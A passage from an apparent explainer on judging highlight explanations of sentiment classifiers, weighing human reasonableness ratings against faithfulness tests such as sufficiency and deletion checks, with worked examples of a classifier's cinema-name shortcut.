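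When the evidence in two explanations seemed equally good, participants tended to prefer the one with more highlighted text. The test was also difficult because the worse product-review classifier was undertrained. Such a classifier may make many small mistakes without relying on the kind of conspicuous shortcut that could be easier to notice, such as a cinema's name.

A faithful highlight can look wrong even when the classifier is not at fault. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) examined classifiers for Amazon reviews in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* and found words that seem to point to the wrong label but predict well on new reviews. "Problems" is a sign of a positive review, presumably because satisfied customers write that they had no problems. "Fit" is a sign of a negative review of car products, because people tend to mention fit when a part did not fit.

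In a study with 300 participants, Qu and colleagues tried several ways of explaining such words. People who saw only how often a word appeared in positive and negative reviews could name the right label, but did not find this information helpful or trustworthy. Participants did best when they also saw example reviews or typical phrases containing the word. A rater who rejects "problems" as evidence may therefore change their mind after reading a few reviews.

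A low rating of a faithful highlight is a reason to investigate. For "Odeon", researchers could replace the name with another cinema's and see whether the prediction changes. They could also check whether "Odeon" still predicts praise in reviews from another website. If the prediction changes and the name doesn't predict praise on the other website, the classifier has learned a shortcut.

Ratings and faithfulness tests answer different questions, so their combination is more informative than either result alone.

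| | Tests suggest that the classifier used the words | Tests suggest that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| High reasonableness rating | The classifier probably used evidence that people accept | The highlight is persuasive but misleading, like A |
| Low reasonableness rating | The classifier may use a shortcut, like B, or a valid but surprising word | The explanation method probably made a mistake |

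### Choosing methods by their ratings

The dispute matters more when researchers use ratings to select or train explanation methods. Suppose a classifier relies on sensible words in 80 of 100 reviews and on the name of a cinema in the other 20. A method that faithfully marks the words the classifier relied on averages 4.6 for reasonableness on the 80 reviews and 1.5 on the 20, or 3.98 overall. Another method always marks words that suit the label and averages 4.6 on all 100. The second method scores 0.62 points higher only because it doesn't show the classifier's reliance on the cinema's name in the 20 reviews where the user most needed a warning.

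In the *Aligning* paper, Jacovi and Goldberg object to this kind of selection on ethical grounds, because it rewards a method for persuading users who want to understand the decision. They liken a faithful explanation of a wrong decision to an innocent mistake, and a merely persuasive one to a lie.

Defenders of ratings can reply that a faithful explanation is useless if nobody can understand it. Herrewijnen and colleagues take a similar position. They want researchers to judge explanations by whether people can act on them, and they suggest that language models could translate technical explanations into plain language. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they warn that a translation may omit or invent causes. They therefore treat usefulness as a requirement in addition to faithfulness.

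One compromise is to test for faithfulness first and use ratings only to choose among the highlights that pass. Jacovi and Goldberg propose a procedure that could serve as this test. The classifier labels the full text, a second component selects some words, and the system accepts the selection only if the classifier gives the same label to those words alone. Highlight A would fail because the invented classifier gives "wonderful" and "happy" only a 0.43 probability of being positive. Highlight B would pass with 0.93.

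This check guarantees that the selected words are enough for the classifier to reach the same label, but not that they include everything the classifier used. If someone added "acting" and "left" to highlight A, the probability might rise just above 0.5, and the highlight would pass without including "Odeon". Raters would then prefer it to the highlight "Odeon". A deletion test would catch the omission because the classifier would remain confident after all four words were deleted. Researchers should therefore apply both checks before asking anyone which highlight looks better.
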